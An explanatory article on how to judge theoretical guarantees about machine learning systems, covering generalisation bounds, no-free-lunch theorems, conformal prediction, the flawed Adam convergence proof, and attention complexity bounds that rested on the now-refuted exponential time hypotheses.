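# Standards of evidence for theoretical guarantees about machine learning systems

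## What a theoretical guarantee about a learning system is

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of a person writing the rule by hand. A theoretical guarantee about a learning system is a mathematically proven statement that the system has some property whenever certain assumptions hold. Researchers have proved guarantees that a classifier's error on new data stays below a given number, that small changes to an image do not change a network's answer, and that a trained model reveals little about any one person in its training data. Others offer broader theories, such as formulas for how fast performance improves as models grow, accounts of what intelligence is, and theorems on whether anyone could control an advanced AI. People cite all of these as reasons to trust a system, to fear it or to forecast what it will do, but some support those conclusions much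 better than others.

### A classifier for papayas

The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the basic vocabulary with an example. A newcomer to a Pacific island wants to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya is tasty. The newcomer buys some papayas and records the colour, softness and taste of each. These records are the training data. A learning algorithm takes them and returns a classifier, a rule that assigns "tasty" or "not tasty" to every combination of colour and softness. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is, here 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The training error is the average loss over the papayas already tasted. The newcomer cares instead about the true error, which is the probability of a wrong prediction on a new papaya from the same population. The generalisation gap is the difference between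 the two errors.

The learner can observe only the training error, which can be useless as a guide to the true error. Suppose half the island's papayas are tasty, and a classifier memorises the list of papayas already tasted. If a new papaya has exactly the same colour and softness as one on the list, the classifier returns the recorded verdict; otherwise it answers "not tasty". Its training error is zero, but its true error is 1/2 because a new papaya almost never matches an old one exactly. This failure is called overfitting. The usual remedy is to decide, before tasting any papayas, which rules the algorithm may choose from. It might consider only rectangles, meaning rules that label a papaya tasty if its colour lies between two values and its softness between two others. The permitted set of rules is the hypothesis class, and the restriction is an inductive bias, a commitment in advance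 about what sort of rule is likely to be right.

### The template

Most guarantees about learning fit one sentence: under assumptions A, with probability at least 1 − δ, property P holds of object X.

For the papayas, X is any rectangle in the class that makes no mistakes on the training data, and P is "the true error is at most ε". A has three conditions. First, the papayas in the sample are independent draws from the same population as future papayas (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). Second, some rectangle in the class classifies every papaya correctly. Third, the number of papayas tasted, m, is at least ln(|H|/δ)/ε, where |H| is the number of rectangles in the class. The δ allows for an unlucky sample. Even on an island where 70% of papayas are tasty, there is a small chance that none of the ones the newcomer buys are. The probability in the guarantee is therefore over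 possible training sets. Readers often mistake it for the chance that the next verdict is right.

The proof starts with one bad rectangle, meaning one with true error above ε. The chance that it classifies all m training papayas correctly is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any bad rectangle in the class does so is at most the sum of these chances, which is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula. With 100 levels each of colour and softness, there are about 25.5 million rectangles, and 201 papayas are enough for a true error of at most 10% with δ at 5%.

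The proof uses each assumption at a specific step, and without the assumption that step fails. Independence justifies multiplying the probabilities to get (1 − ε)^m. Because a perfect rectangle exists, the algorithm can always find a rectangle that makes no mistakes on the training data. A finite class keeps the sum finite.

### Theorems, sampling statements and regularities

The papaya result is a theorem. Its proof uses no data, and it holds for every population that meets the assumptions. People also use the words "guarantee" and "law" for two kinds of claim that rest on measurement.

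Suppose the newcomer now has a finished classifier, tests it on 1,000 new papayas and counts 80 wrong verdicts. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem about averages, the chance that the observed error on m new examples differs from the true error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). For 1,000 papayas and δ of 5%, ε is 4.3 percentage points, so the newcomer can report a true error between 3.7% and 12.3%. This statement uses a theorem, but its informative number, 8%, came from tasting fruit. The calculation also requires the newcomer to have fixed the classifier before drawing the sample, since even the memorising classifier would score perfectly on its own training data. A sampling statement covers only this classifier on this population and doesn't explain why the classifier works.

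An empirical regularity is supported only by repeated measurement, without proof. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares neural scaling laws, which are formulas for how loss falls as models and datasets grow, to the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Hooke. The paper calls for a theory of neural networks that prioritises accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds. An empirical regularity can be far more informative than any theorem now available, but it carries no assurance outside the range in which it has been measured. Boyle's law, for example, becomes inaccurate at high pressure, and low-pressure data show no sign of this.

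### Why the assumptions must include one about the data

The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a guarantee with nothing in A about the world. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example. Bowls of oatmeal are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. An algorithm is given binary labels for six kinds and must predict the labels of the other two, which have four possible combinations. Whatever it predicts, it gets both labels right in one combination, one right in two, and neither right in the last, so its average error over the four is 1/2. The same holds for every algorithm, including one that predicts the opposite of whatever pattern the six labels show.

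David Wolpert proved the general version in the 1990s, showing that every learning algorithm has an error of 1/2 on cases outside its training data when that error is averaged uniformly over all possible ways of labelling the cases. Wolpert concluded that all algorithms are equivalent on average. Choosing the method that does best on held-out data, known as cross-validation, would then have no better formal justification than choosing the method that does worst.

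Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version that needs no averaging. It covers any algorithm that sorts cases into two classes and any training set smaller than half the number of possible cases. For each such algorithm and training set size, there is a population that some rule classifies perfectly, but on which the algorithm has a probability of at least 1/7 of returning a classifier with an error of at least 1/8. This is because the training labels give the algorithm no information about the remaining cases, so some labelling of those cases contradicts its answers.

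Researchers dispute how much follows from this. The uniform average is itself an assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, drawing on earlier critics, point out that it amounts to stipulating that seen cases carry no information about unseen ones, which would make learning impossible. Wolpert answered that anyone who believes the real distribution of problems favours a given algorithm should justify that belief formally. Wolpert kept this position in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), arguing that scientists' preference for cross-validation has to correspond to a bias towards some particular distribution of targets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must also justify the uniform weighting and has not done so. They accept the weaker claim that no algorithm that takes only data as input does well in every situation where some algorithm does well. Many standard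 algorithms also take a model as input, such as the class of rectangles, and their guarantees are relative to that model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's reading is better because it needs no weighting of possible worlds.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested whether real data look like the uniform average that the theorem assumes. Random labels almost never compress, meaning that no program much shorter than the list of labels will reproduce it. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks as compressors, counting the size of the network and of the decompression code against the saving. The labels of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and of most of the tabular datasets they tried compressed well enough to reject uniform randomness with extremely high confidence. The theorem still holds, but its averaging assumption does not describe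 the data on which people train.

Any guarantee therefore rests on an assumption about the data. The papaya theorem assumes that some rectangle predicts taste perfectly. Without that assumption, the conclusion weakens to "the true error is within ε of that of the best rectangle in the class". If every rectangle predicts taste poorly, this guarantee is true but useless to the newcomer. Both versions also assume that the data are i.i.d., so neither covers papayas from another island.

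### What an experiment can refute

The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was impressed by the contrast between Einstein and the psychoanalysts. Relativity implied that massive bodies deflect light, which was improbable under the physics of the day, and a negative result in 1919 would have refuted it. Psychoanalysis, however, could accommodate any human behaviour Popper could think of. In his view, Marxism had once made real predictions, but when they failed, its followers rescued it with ad hoc additions. Popper therefore wanted investigators to agree beforehand on which observations would count as a refutation.

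A theorem is not an empirical theory by this criterion, and Popper classed logic with the non-sciences. A theorem has the form "if A, then P", and finding a system without P does not contradict it. Either A is false of that system, the measurement was bad, or the proof contains a mistake, which is a matter for mathematicians. But the claim that a given system satisfies A is a factual claim that an experiment can show to be false.

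Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, repeatedly moves the parameters a step downhill on the loss, with a step size η. If the loss is a quadratic in one parameter, λx²/2, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. When the curvature λ exceeds 2/η, that factor is below −1, and x swings back and forth across the minimum, farther each time. This follows from algebra, so no experiment could overturn it. If a quadratic also described a network's loss, training would diverge once the curvature passed 2/η. Experiments that Simon and colleagues review show the curvature climbing to 2/η and then hovering at or just above it, without divergence. The algebra still holds, but a quadratic doesn't describe a real network's loss well enough to predict whether training will diverge. The failure was also useful, because later work traced the stability to third-order terms, which a quadratic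 leaves out and which turn the oscillations into movement towards flatter regions.

Popper granted that in practice a single conflicting observation is never enough to refute a theory, since instruments can be faulty and observers biased. If a guarantee with five assumptions fails in the field, at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure alone does not show which.

The opposite danger is that a theory agrees with the data because it could hardly have done otherwise. A free parameter is a number that a theory leaves open and researchers fit to the data. A curve with three free parameters can pass through almost any three measured points, so its fit to them is no more impressive than the memorising classifier's zero training error. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo rejects as too strict a proposed rule that data used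 to build a hypothesis can never also test it. For example, someone who counts the people in a room uses the count to form a hypothesis about how many there are, and the same count is excellent evidence for that hypothesis.

Mayo's replacement is severity. Data support a claim to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. The claim must agree with the data, and the agreement would probably have been worse if the claim were false. A head count meets both conditions, but a three-parameter curve through three points meets only the first. Mayo's example of a failure is a set of clinical trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010. Over 100 patients signed up for the trials, which relied on a model that was supposed to predict which chemotherapy would work for each patient. A student objected that the developers had removed more than half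 of the samples, keeping only those that best fitted the model in cross-validation. When outside researchers kept training and test data apart, the predictions were no better than chance. The reported agreement was real, but the developers' method would have produced it even for a useless model.

A claim also does not pass a severe test just by beating a weak rival. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) gives the example of seeing a white swan. This refutes "all swans are black" and so favours "90% of swans are white" over it as strongly as possible, but it does almost nothing to rule out the possibility that only 30% are white.

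Many Bayesian statisticians hold that once the data are in, the evidence depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the data, so neither the severity of the test nor the procedure that produced the data matters. Mayo answers that one can always invent a hypothesis afterwards that makes the data certain, and that judging by fit alone would give it the highest possible rating. This disagreement makes little difference to how learning theories are judged. Bayesians also have reason to distrust free parameters, because a theory that spreads its probability over many outcomes assigns little to each. Both sides would also count discarded samples as missing evidence.

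Evaluators of AI systems have begun to include falsifiability in their rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, requires developers to state what results could have significantly changed their conclusions. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) treats the claim that an algorithm predicts what its makers intend as a hypothesis, and sets out a test that the algorithm would probably fail if the claim were false.

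These points suggest an order of work for deciding how far to believe a guarantee. The first step is to read the exact claim, the assumptions and the proof, since this takes the least effort. The next is to calculate whether the bound excludes anything once the real numbers are in it, and whether a plain test on fresh data would have excluded more. For a single trained network, the choice is then between a proof, a statistical certificate and an estimate. Once the system is running, an audit can look for violations of whatever guarantee it carries. A predictive theory is tested differently, by deriving a consequence that could turn out false and then measuring it, as researchers have done with scaling exponents and thresholds. Theories of intelligence and theorems about AI safety are best left until last, because they need all of these checks and their mathematics is furthest from any actual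 machine.

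## Reading the theorem: its claim, its assumptions and its proof

Abstracts shorten theorems to phrases such as "valid predictions from any model" or "attention needs quadratic time". To judge such a phrase, a reader has to expand it into the template above (assumptions A, a probability, a property P and an object X). The object may be a training algorithm, one trained model or a whole deployed system, and a theorem about an algorithm can hold even if a particular model trained with that algorithm does badly. The order of "for every" and "there is" (the quantifiers) also changes the claim. For example, saying that every lock has a key that opens it doesn't mean that one key opens every lock. A finite-sample theorem gives a number for a dataset of a given size. An asymptotic theorem describes what happens as the size grows without limit, and it may take effect only at sizes that never occur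 in practice. A worst-case theorem covers every allowed input or data distribution, while an average-case theorem covers only the average over a specified distribution.

### Split conformal prediction

The theorem behind split conformal prediction is a good one to practise on because it is short, true and easy to read too much into. The method turns any predictive model's outputs into sets that contain the true answer at a chosen rate. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who wants to tell patients a range, instead of a single number, for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure.

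The doctor splits past records into two parts and fits a model of any kind to the first part. For each of the n records in the second part, the calibration set, the doctor computes the residual, which is the absolute difference between the predicted and the actual drop in pressure. For ranges meant to be right at a rate of 1 − α, the doctor computes k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and takes the k-th smallest residual, q. The range for any new patient is the model's prediction plus or minus q. With 99 calibration records and a target of 90%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest residual is 6 mmHg and the model predicts a drop of 12, the range is 6 to 18. For a classifier that gives each label a probability, one minus the probability of the true label can replace the residual. The output is then the set of all labels for which one minus the probability is at most q.

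The proof needs only one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the calibration records and the new patient were equally likely to turn up in any order. Independent draws from one population satisfy it. Under exchangeability, the new patient's residual is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking of all n + 1 residuals. The range contains the true value when that place is k or lower. If no two residuals are equal, then

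1 − α ≤ P(the range contains the true value) = k/(n + 1) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The probability is exactly 90% with 99 records. With only eight records, k is nine, but there is no ninth residual, so the method returns an infinite range.

This is a finite-sample guarantee, and it holds for every distribution and every model. With a bad model the guarantee still holds, but the residuals are large, so the doctor gets ranges too wide to use. The 90% probability is taken over the whole procedure, including the draw of the calibration records. A hospital that calibrates once and then uses the same q for a year has made only one draw, so its long-run rate will usually differ from 90%. With 99 records, the standard deviation of that rate across calibration sets is about 3 percentage points, so a long-run rate of 86% at one hospital is consistent with the theorem.

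Exchangeability is the assumption to check. It fails if the new patients come from another clinic, if the drug's formulation has changed since the doctor collected the records, or if somebody used the calibration records to choose between models.

### Coverage on average and coverage for each group

The 90% is also an average over patients, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Suppose that 80% of patients are under 65 and the ranges are right for 95% of them, but for only 70% of older patients. Then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, and the guarantee holds, but an older patient who hears "90%" will think the ranges are more reliable for people their age than they are. The theorem puts no limit on the gap between groups beyond what the average requires. As Barber and colleagues point out, the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 as long as they were right often enough for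 other patients to keep the average at 90%.

A patient wants conditional coverage, a rate of at least 1 − α among people with exactly their own features. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee this for all distributions. If the features vary continuously, any method with this guarantee produces ranges of infinite expected length at almost every point. No two patients then have exactly the same features, so the data cannot rule out that outcomes at one exact combination of features differ from those at nearby combinations.

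Barber and colleagues then asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, for example 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Running split conformal prediction at 99.5% is a crude way to achieve this. The ranges then miss for at most 0.5% of all patients, so the miss rate in any such group is at most 5%, even if every miss falls in that group. In general, to guarantee 1 − α coverage in every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population, the method has to run at 1 − αδ. Their main theorem is that, again for features that vary continuously, no method with this guarantee can do essentially better than this one in the expected width of its ranges.

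How much the range widens depends on how often outcomes fall far from the prediction. If they are normally distributed around it, going from 95% to 99.5% widens the range from 3.9 standard deviations to 5.6, which many doctors could accept. To protect every group that makes up 1% of the population, the method would have to run at 99.95%. The range would then be 7.0 standard deviations wide, and the doctor would need at least 1,999 calibration records for it to be finite. If the outcomes had heavier tails, the range would widen more in both cases. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating a conditional mean or median.

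Naming the groups in advance avoids this problem. If the doctor calibrates separately for patients under 65 and for older ones, each group gets its own 90% coverage, though the older patients get wider ranges. Barber and colleagues extend this to large collections of overlapping groups. The outcome depends on the collection's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its groups can split in every possible way. When the dimension is well below δ times the number of records, their method gives ranges of nearly the best possible width, provided that the errors behave regularly. They also prove that no method can improve on the crude one for a sufficiently rich collection, with a dimension of at least about twice the number of records. A developer who advertises "90% coverage" without naming any groups is therefore promising it only on average over all patients.

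### The error in Adam's convergence proof

The proof of conformal coverage is short and easy to follow. Most proofs in machine learning run to pages of appendix, and a published theorem can be false. The best-known case concerns Adam, one of the most widely used methods for training neural networks. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published it in 2015 with a proof that it converges. In 2018 Reddi, Kale and Kumar, in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, found an error in the proof and gave counterexamples to the theorem.

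Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient g by a fixed step size α. Adam also divides by the square root of v, a running average of squared gradients. In each round it updates v to β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², so a small β₂ gives older gradients little weight. Adam also averages the gradients themselves, using a second setting β₁, which is zero here. The theorem concerns a game in which the algorithm picks a point x in each round and then incurs a loss. The loss function may change from round to round. The algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed point in hindsight. Kingma and Ba claimed that the average regret per round goes to zero when the loss functions are convex, meaning bowl-shaped or straight.

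One of the counterexamples uses only straight lines. The point x has to stay between −1 and 1, and the losses repeat in cycles of three: 3x, −x, −x. Over a cycle they add up to x, so the best fixed point is −1. Plain gradient descent moves by −3α + α + α = −α per cycle, in the right direction. For Adam with β₂ = 0.1, the values settle into this pattern:

| Loss in the round | Gradient | √v | Adam's step |
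|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3 | 2.86 | −1.05α |
| −x | −1 | 1.31 | +0.76α |
| −x | −1 | 1.04 | +0.97α |

The steps add up to +0.68α, so Adam drifts to x = 1, the worst point available. Only the large gradient pushes x the right way, but it also inflates v in the same round, so Adam shrinks it by nearly a factor of three. By the next round, most of its contribution to v has decayed. Once x is near 1, the loss over each cycle is about 2 higher than it would have been at −1, so the average regret doesn't go to zero.

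The error in the proof is at the matching point. Write x* for the best fixed point. Squaring the distance from x* before and after a step, and rearranging, gives a bound on the regret in round t:

g(xₜ − x*) ≤ (√vₜ/2α)[(xₜ − x*)² − (xₜ₊₁ − x*)²] + αg²/(2√vₜ).

If we add this up over all rounds and collect terms, each squared distance (xₜ − x*)² is multiplied by (√vₜ − √vₜ₋₁)/2α. The proof replaced every squared distance with its largest possible value, which reduces the sum to a single term. That step gives an upper bound only if none of the multipliers is negative. The multipliers are never negative for plain gradient descent with a constant or shrinking step size. In the table, however, √v falls from 2.86 to 1.31 and then to 1.04, so two of the three multipliers are negative and the step does not give a valid upper bound.

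The counterexample counts because it satisfies every assumption of the theorem, but it does not show that Adam is a bad optimiser. It sets β₂ to 0.1, whereas the usual setting in practice is 0.999. At 0.999, √v stays close to 1.91 in every round, and Adam moves by about −0.52α per cycle on the same losses, towards the right answer. Reddi, Kale and Kumar did prove that for every fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, there is some problem on which Adam fails. But as *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) observes, that problem has to depend on the settings. A developer starts with a given problem and then chooses the settings, which reverses the order of the quantifiers. The 2022 paper shows that Adam can converge in this case with its update rule unchanged.

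Reddi, Kale and Kumar also proposed a repair, AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far. That quantity can't fall, so the multipliers can't be negative, and the regret provably grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. According to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026), Adam still appears to be the more widely used of the two. People who had relied on the theorem lost their guarantee, but practitioners had adopted Adam because it trained their networks well, and the failure of a theorem about convex losses gave them little reason to stop.

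### What a machine-checked proof settles

A proof assistant would have caught the error in the Adam proof, which stood in print for about three years. In a system such as Lean, a mathematician, or now often an AI model, writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows. For the Adam proof, the checker would have rejected the regrouped sum without a proof that √v never decreases. Formal checking also finds errors in mathematics that specialists have long accepted. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math finished a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

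Once the checker accepts a proof, a reader can stop worrying about its steps, but still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, which the checker can't do. Researchers formalised parts of learning theory in Lean in 2025 and 2026, and the comparison takes some care there because the field's basic quantities are averages. Lean's main mathematical library gives every integral a value, and it sets the integral of a function to zero when no finite integral exists. Suppose a formal theorem concludes that a model's expected loss is at most ε. If the true expected loss is infinite, the formal one is zero, so the conclusion holds even though the model is as bad as possible. An extra assumption that the expected loss is finite rules this case out, and a reader should look for it.

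A theorem's assumptions may also contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof checker would then accept even a proof that a learner needs no data. The easiest way to guard against this is to ask for one concrete example that satisfies all the assumptions. For the papaya theorem, the example could be an island where a single rectangle separates the tasty fruit from the rest.

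The largest recent test of such a comparison comes from the theory of computation. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true or false for N variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins at most three variables or their negations with "or". Trying every choice takes about 2^N steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cN) steps. Nobody had proved it, but hundreds of results assumed it. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it. As Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm solves the problem for any fixed clause length in a time whose main factor is

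2^O(N log log N / √log N).

The exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of N, which is enough for a refutation. An internal Claude model found a second refutation, which Anthropic published as *A 2^o(N) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both refutations come with Lean proofs.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider compared OpenAI's Lean statement with the intended theorem and found that it correctly expresses the refutation, though with a somewhat weaker running time than the paper gives. The refutation has therefore been machine-checked, but the exact formula above rests on the written proof. Szeider also calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm tries every possibility on all inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. This doesn't weaken the theorem, which is asymptotic,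 but readers can't learn it from the phrase "subexponential algorithm" or from a proof checker.

### Theorems that rest on unproved conjectures

A theorem can be correctly proved and faithfully stated and still give no support to its conclusion, because its assumptions include a conjecture. Results on how much computation attention requires are an example. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use attention to relate each token (a word or part of one) to all the others. Each of the n tokens has a query q, a key k and a value, all of which are lists of numbers. The output for one token is a weighted average of all the values, in which the weight of token j is proportional to e^(q·kⱼ). The direct method compares every query with every key, so a text twice as long takes four times as much computation. Many engineers have looked for a method whose computation grows more slowly,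 without losing accuracy.

*On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proves that the time to compute self-attention must grow essentially as n², where n is the input length, unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false. SETH holds that for every ε > 0 there is a clause length k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT with N variables in 2^((1−ε)N) steps. In other words, as the clauses get longer, trying every assignment becomes nearly the best method.

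The proof is a chain of reductions, each showing that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another. The first, from earlier work, reduces k-SAT to a problem about vectors. It splits the N variables into two halves and lists all 2^(N/2) ways to assign values to each half. Each assignment becomes a vector with one position per clause, which holds a 0 if the assignment satisfies that clause by itself and a 1 if it doesn't. Two assignments, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors have no 1 in the same position, meaning the vectors are orthogonal. Each list has n = 2^(N/2) vectors, so a method that found an orthogonal pair in n^(2−ε) steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^((1−ε/2)N) steps and refute SETH.

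Duman Keles and colleagues turn this into the question of whether some vector a from one list and some vector b from the other have an inner product of at least t. To answer it with attention, they use the a's as queries and the b's, multiplied by 2 ln n, as keys. In a simplified version of attention without the final normalisation, the output for a query is the sum of e^(2 ln n × a·b) over all b, which is the sum of n^(2a·b). If no pair reaches t, each output is at most n × n^(2(t−1)) = n^(2t−1). If some pair does, at least one output is n^(2t) or more. For a thousand vectors the two cases differ by a factor of at least a thousand, so the outputs show whether such a pair exists. A fast way to compute attention would therefore also find orthogonal pairs fast, which would contradict SETH.

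For the normalised attention that transformers use, this theorem covers exact computation and errors proportional to each output, but not errors of a fixed absolute size. Alman and Song (2023) addressed that case in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*. They showed that for every q > 0 there are constants such that no algorithm runs in n^(2−q) steps on all inputs when each query and key has a dimension proportional to log n, the entries may be as large as a constant times √log n, and the permitted error shrinks as a power of n. They also gave an algorithm that does not depend on a conjecture and runs in nearly linear time when the entries stay well below √log n. Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues report in *Support Basis* that the entries in real models are rarely that small.

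So the lower bound is asymptotic and worst-case. It doesn't exclude a method that is a hundred times faster at every length, or one that is fast on the inputs that real text produces. It also allows the length d of the queries and keys to grow with n, while a given model has a fixed d. For fixed d, faster methods exist. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives one that takes about n^(2−1/d) steps, and *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) reduces this to nearly linear time for d of 2 or 3 and about n^(4/3) for 4 or 5. The advantage shrinks as d grows. At d = 64, which is closer to the size in real models, the exponent in the 2026 paper is 1.94, and the formula omits factors that also depend on d.

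The refutation of ETH in October 2026 also refuted SETH, because SETH implies ETH. The attention theorems have the form "if SETH holds, then attention needs quadratic time". They are still true, and nobody has found a mistake in the reductions. But an "if" statement with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion, so these theorems, as stated, no longer give any reason to believe that attention needs quadratic time. They don't give a reason to disbelieve it either, because the failure of ETH and SETH does not make their consequences false, as Fortnow notes. *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (2026) draws the same conclusion about a neighbouring family of results, in which the chains of reductions are still valid but have lost their source of hardness.

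The reductions pass through the orthogonal vectors problem, so a reader who knows the proof can keep some of the result by assuming instead the conjecture that this problem needs essentially n² steps. Huang and Chen point out that the attention bounds of Alman and Song and of Gupta and colleagues hold directly under this conjecture. The October algorithms don't refute it. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, explains that a fast method for orthogonal vectors would solve k-SAT fast, but a fast method for k-SAT is not known to help with orthogonal vectors.

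The substitute assumption, the orthogonal vectors conjecture, has lost one argument in its favour. Before October, anyone who doubted it also had to doubt SETH, which had resisted attack for more than two decades. The direct evidence for the conjecture is that decades of work have only slightly improved on checking every pair. For vectors of length c log n, the best known method takes n^(2−1/O(log c)) steps, and the saving in the exponent shrinks towards zero as c grows. Chukhin also proves, without any conjecture, that circuits with a fixed number of layers can't do much better than checking every combination, at least for somewhat longer vectors, but ordinary algorithms are not limited to such circuits. A similar conjecture about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, had the same sort of support and was refuted in the same month by an algorithm that takes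 about n^1.9992 steps. The orthogonal vectors conjecture may well be true, but a cautious reader should now have much less confidence in it than people had in SETH a year ago.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which excludes only algorithms that take 2^(N^(1−ε)) steps for some fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are too slow to violate it. Many lower bounds that assumed ETH still hold under it, with slightly smaller exponents. For 3-SAT on planar formulas, for example, ETH excluded any running time of 2^o(√N), and the older hypothesis still excludes 2^O(N^(1/2−ε)). But the older hypothesis doesn't support the quadratic bound on attention. A method for orthogonal vectors that took n^1.5 steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.75N) steps, which the hypothesis permits. The bound on attention therefore depends on the orthogonal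 vectors conjecture, and no unconditional theorem rules out a faster exact method.

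## Working out whether a bound says more than a test would

A theorem can have a sound proof and true assumptions and still be uninformative about a real model because its bound is too large. A reader can check this in a few minutes by putting the model's size and the amount of data into the bound. An error bound above 100% is vacuous, and one above the error of random guessing is hardly better. A harder standard is to compare the bound with the result of testing the finished model on fresh data, which often gives a much smaller number for less work.

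### A bound for a finite set of models

The papaya theorem assumed that some rectangle makes no mistakes, which is rarely true of real data. Without that assumption, the proof can use Hoeffding's inequality instead. For one model fixed in advance, the chance that its true error exceeds its error on m examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²), without the earlier factor of 2 because only one direction matters. Adding up these chances over the |H| models that training could return, as in the papaya proof, gives at most |H|e^(−2mε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set satisfies

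true error − training error ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

A network with a million 32-bit parameters can take 2^32,000,000 forms, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. With 60,000 training examples, as in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, and δ at 5%, the bound on the gap is 13.6, or 1,360 percentage points. No gap can exceed 100 points, so this bound rules nothing out. It drops below 100 points only when the model can be specified in about 173,000 bits, enough for about 5,400 parameters of 32 bits each. For a model that fits into 8,000 bits, the bound is 21.5 points.

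A developer can avoid fixing the size in advance by choosing a code, such as a file format, before seeing the data and giving each model a share of δ that shrinks as its description gets longer. The term ln|H| then becomes at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C, where C is the model's compressed size in bits. For 8,000 bits, the 2 ln C term adds less than a tenth of a point. The result is called a compression bound, and it can be useful for a million-parameter network if, for example, the network's weights equal a random starting point, fixed beforehand, plus an adjustment determined by a few hundred numbers. The guarantee covers the decompressed network, which may perform worse than the original.

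### Networks that fit random labels

Theorists classically explained why trained models work on new data by saying that the models come from a limited class. For infinite classes, they replaced ln|H| with measures of richness such as the VC dimension. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained the same networks with the same settings. A 1.65-million-parameter version of the Inception network reached 100% training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, no better than guessing, after training on the random ones. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted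 95.2% of the random labels.

The generalisation gap was about 14 points with the true labels and 90 with random labels, although the architecture, the algorithm and the number of images were the same. A bound calculated only from those three has the same value in both cases. It must be at least 90 points to hold for random labels, so it cannot explain a gap of 14. This rules out explanations based on the VC dimension, on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels, and on uniform stability, which measures how much changing one example can alter the trained model in the worst case.

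Regularisation, the use of deliberate restraints on training, doesn't explain the small gap either. When Zhang and colleagues switched off two common restraints, Inception's test accuracy on true labels fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the learning algorithm has no simple model class but still generalises well. If the class had been simple, training error on the random labels would have been high.

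The random-label experiment does not rule out compression bounds, because they depend on the trained network. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and recording a random choice among ten labels for each takes about 166,000 bits. A network that reproduces all of these labels needs a description about as long, so its compression bound is at least 107 percentage points. That bound is vacuous, as it should be for random labels, but it can be much smaller for a network that has found a real pattern.

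### The first bounds that excluded something

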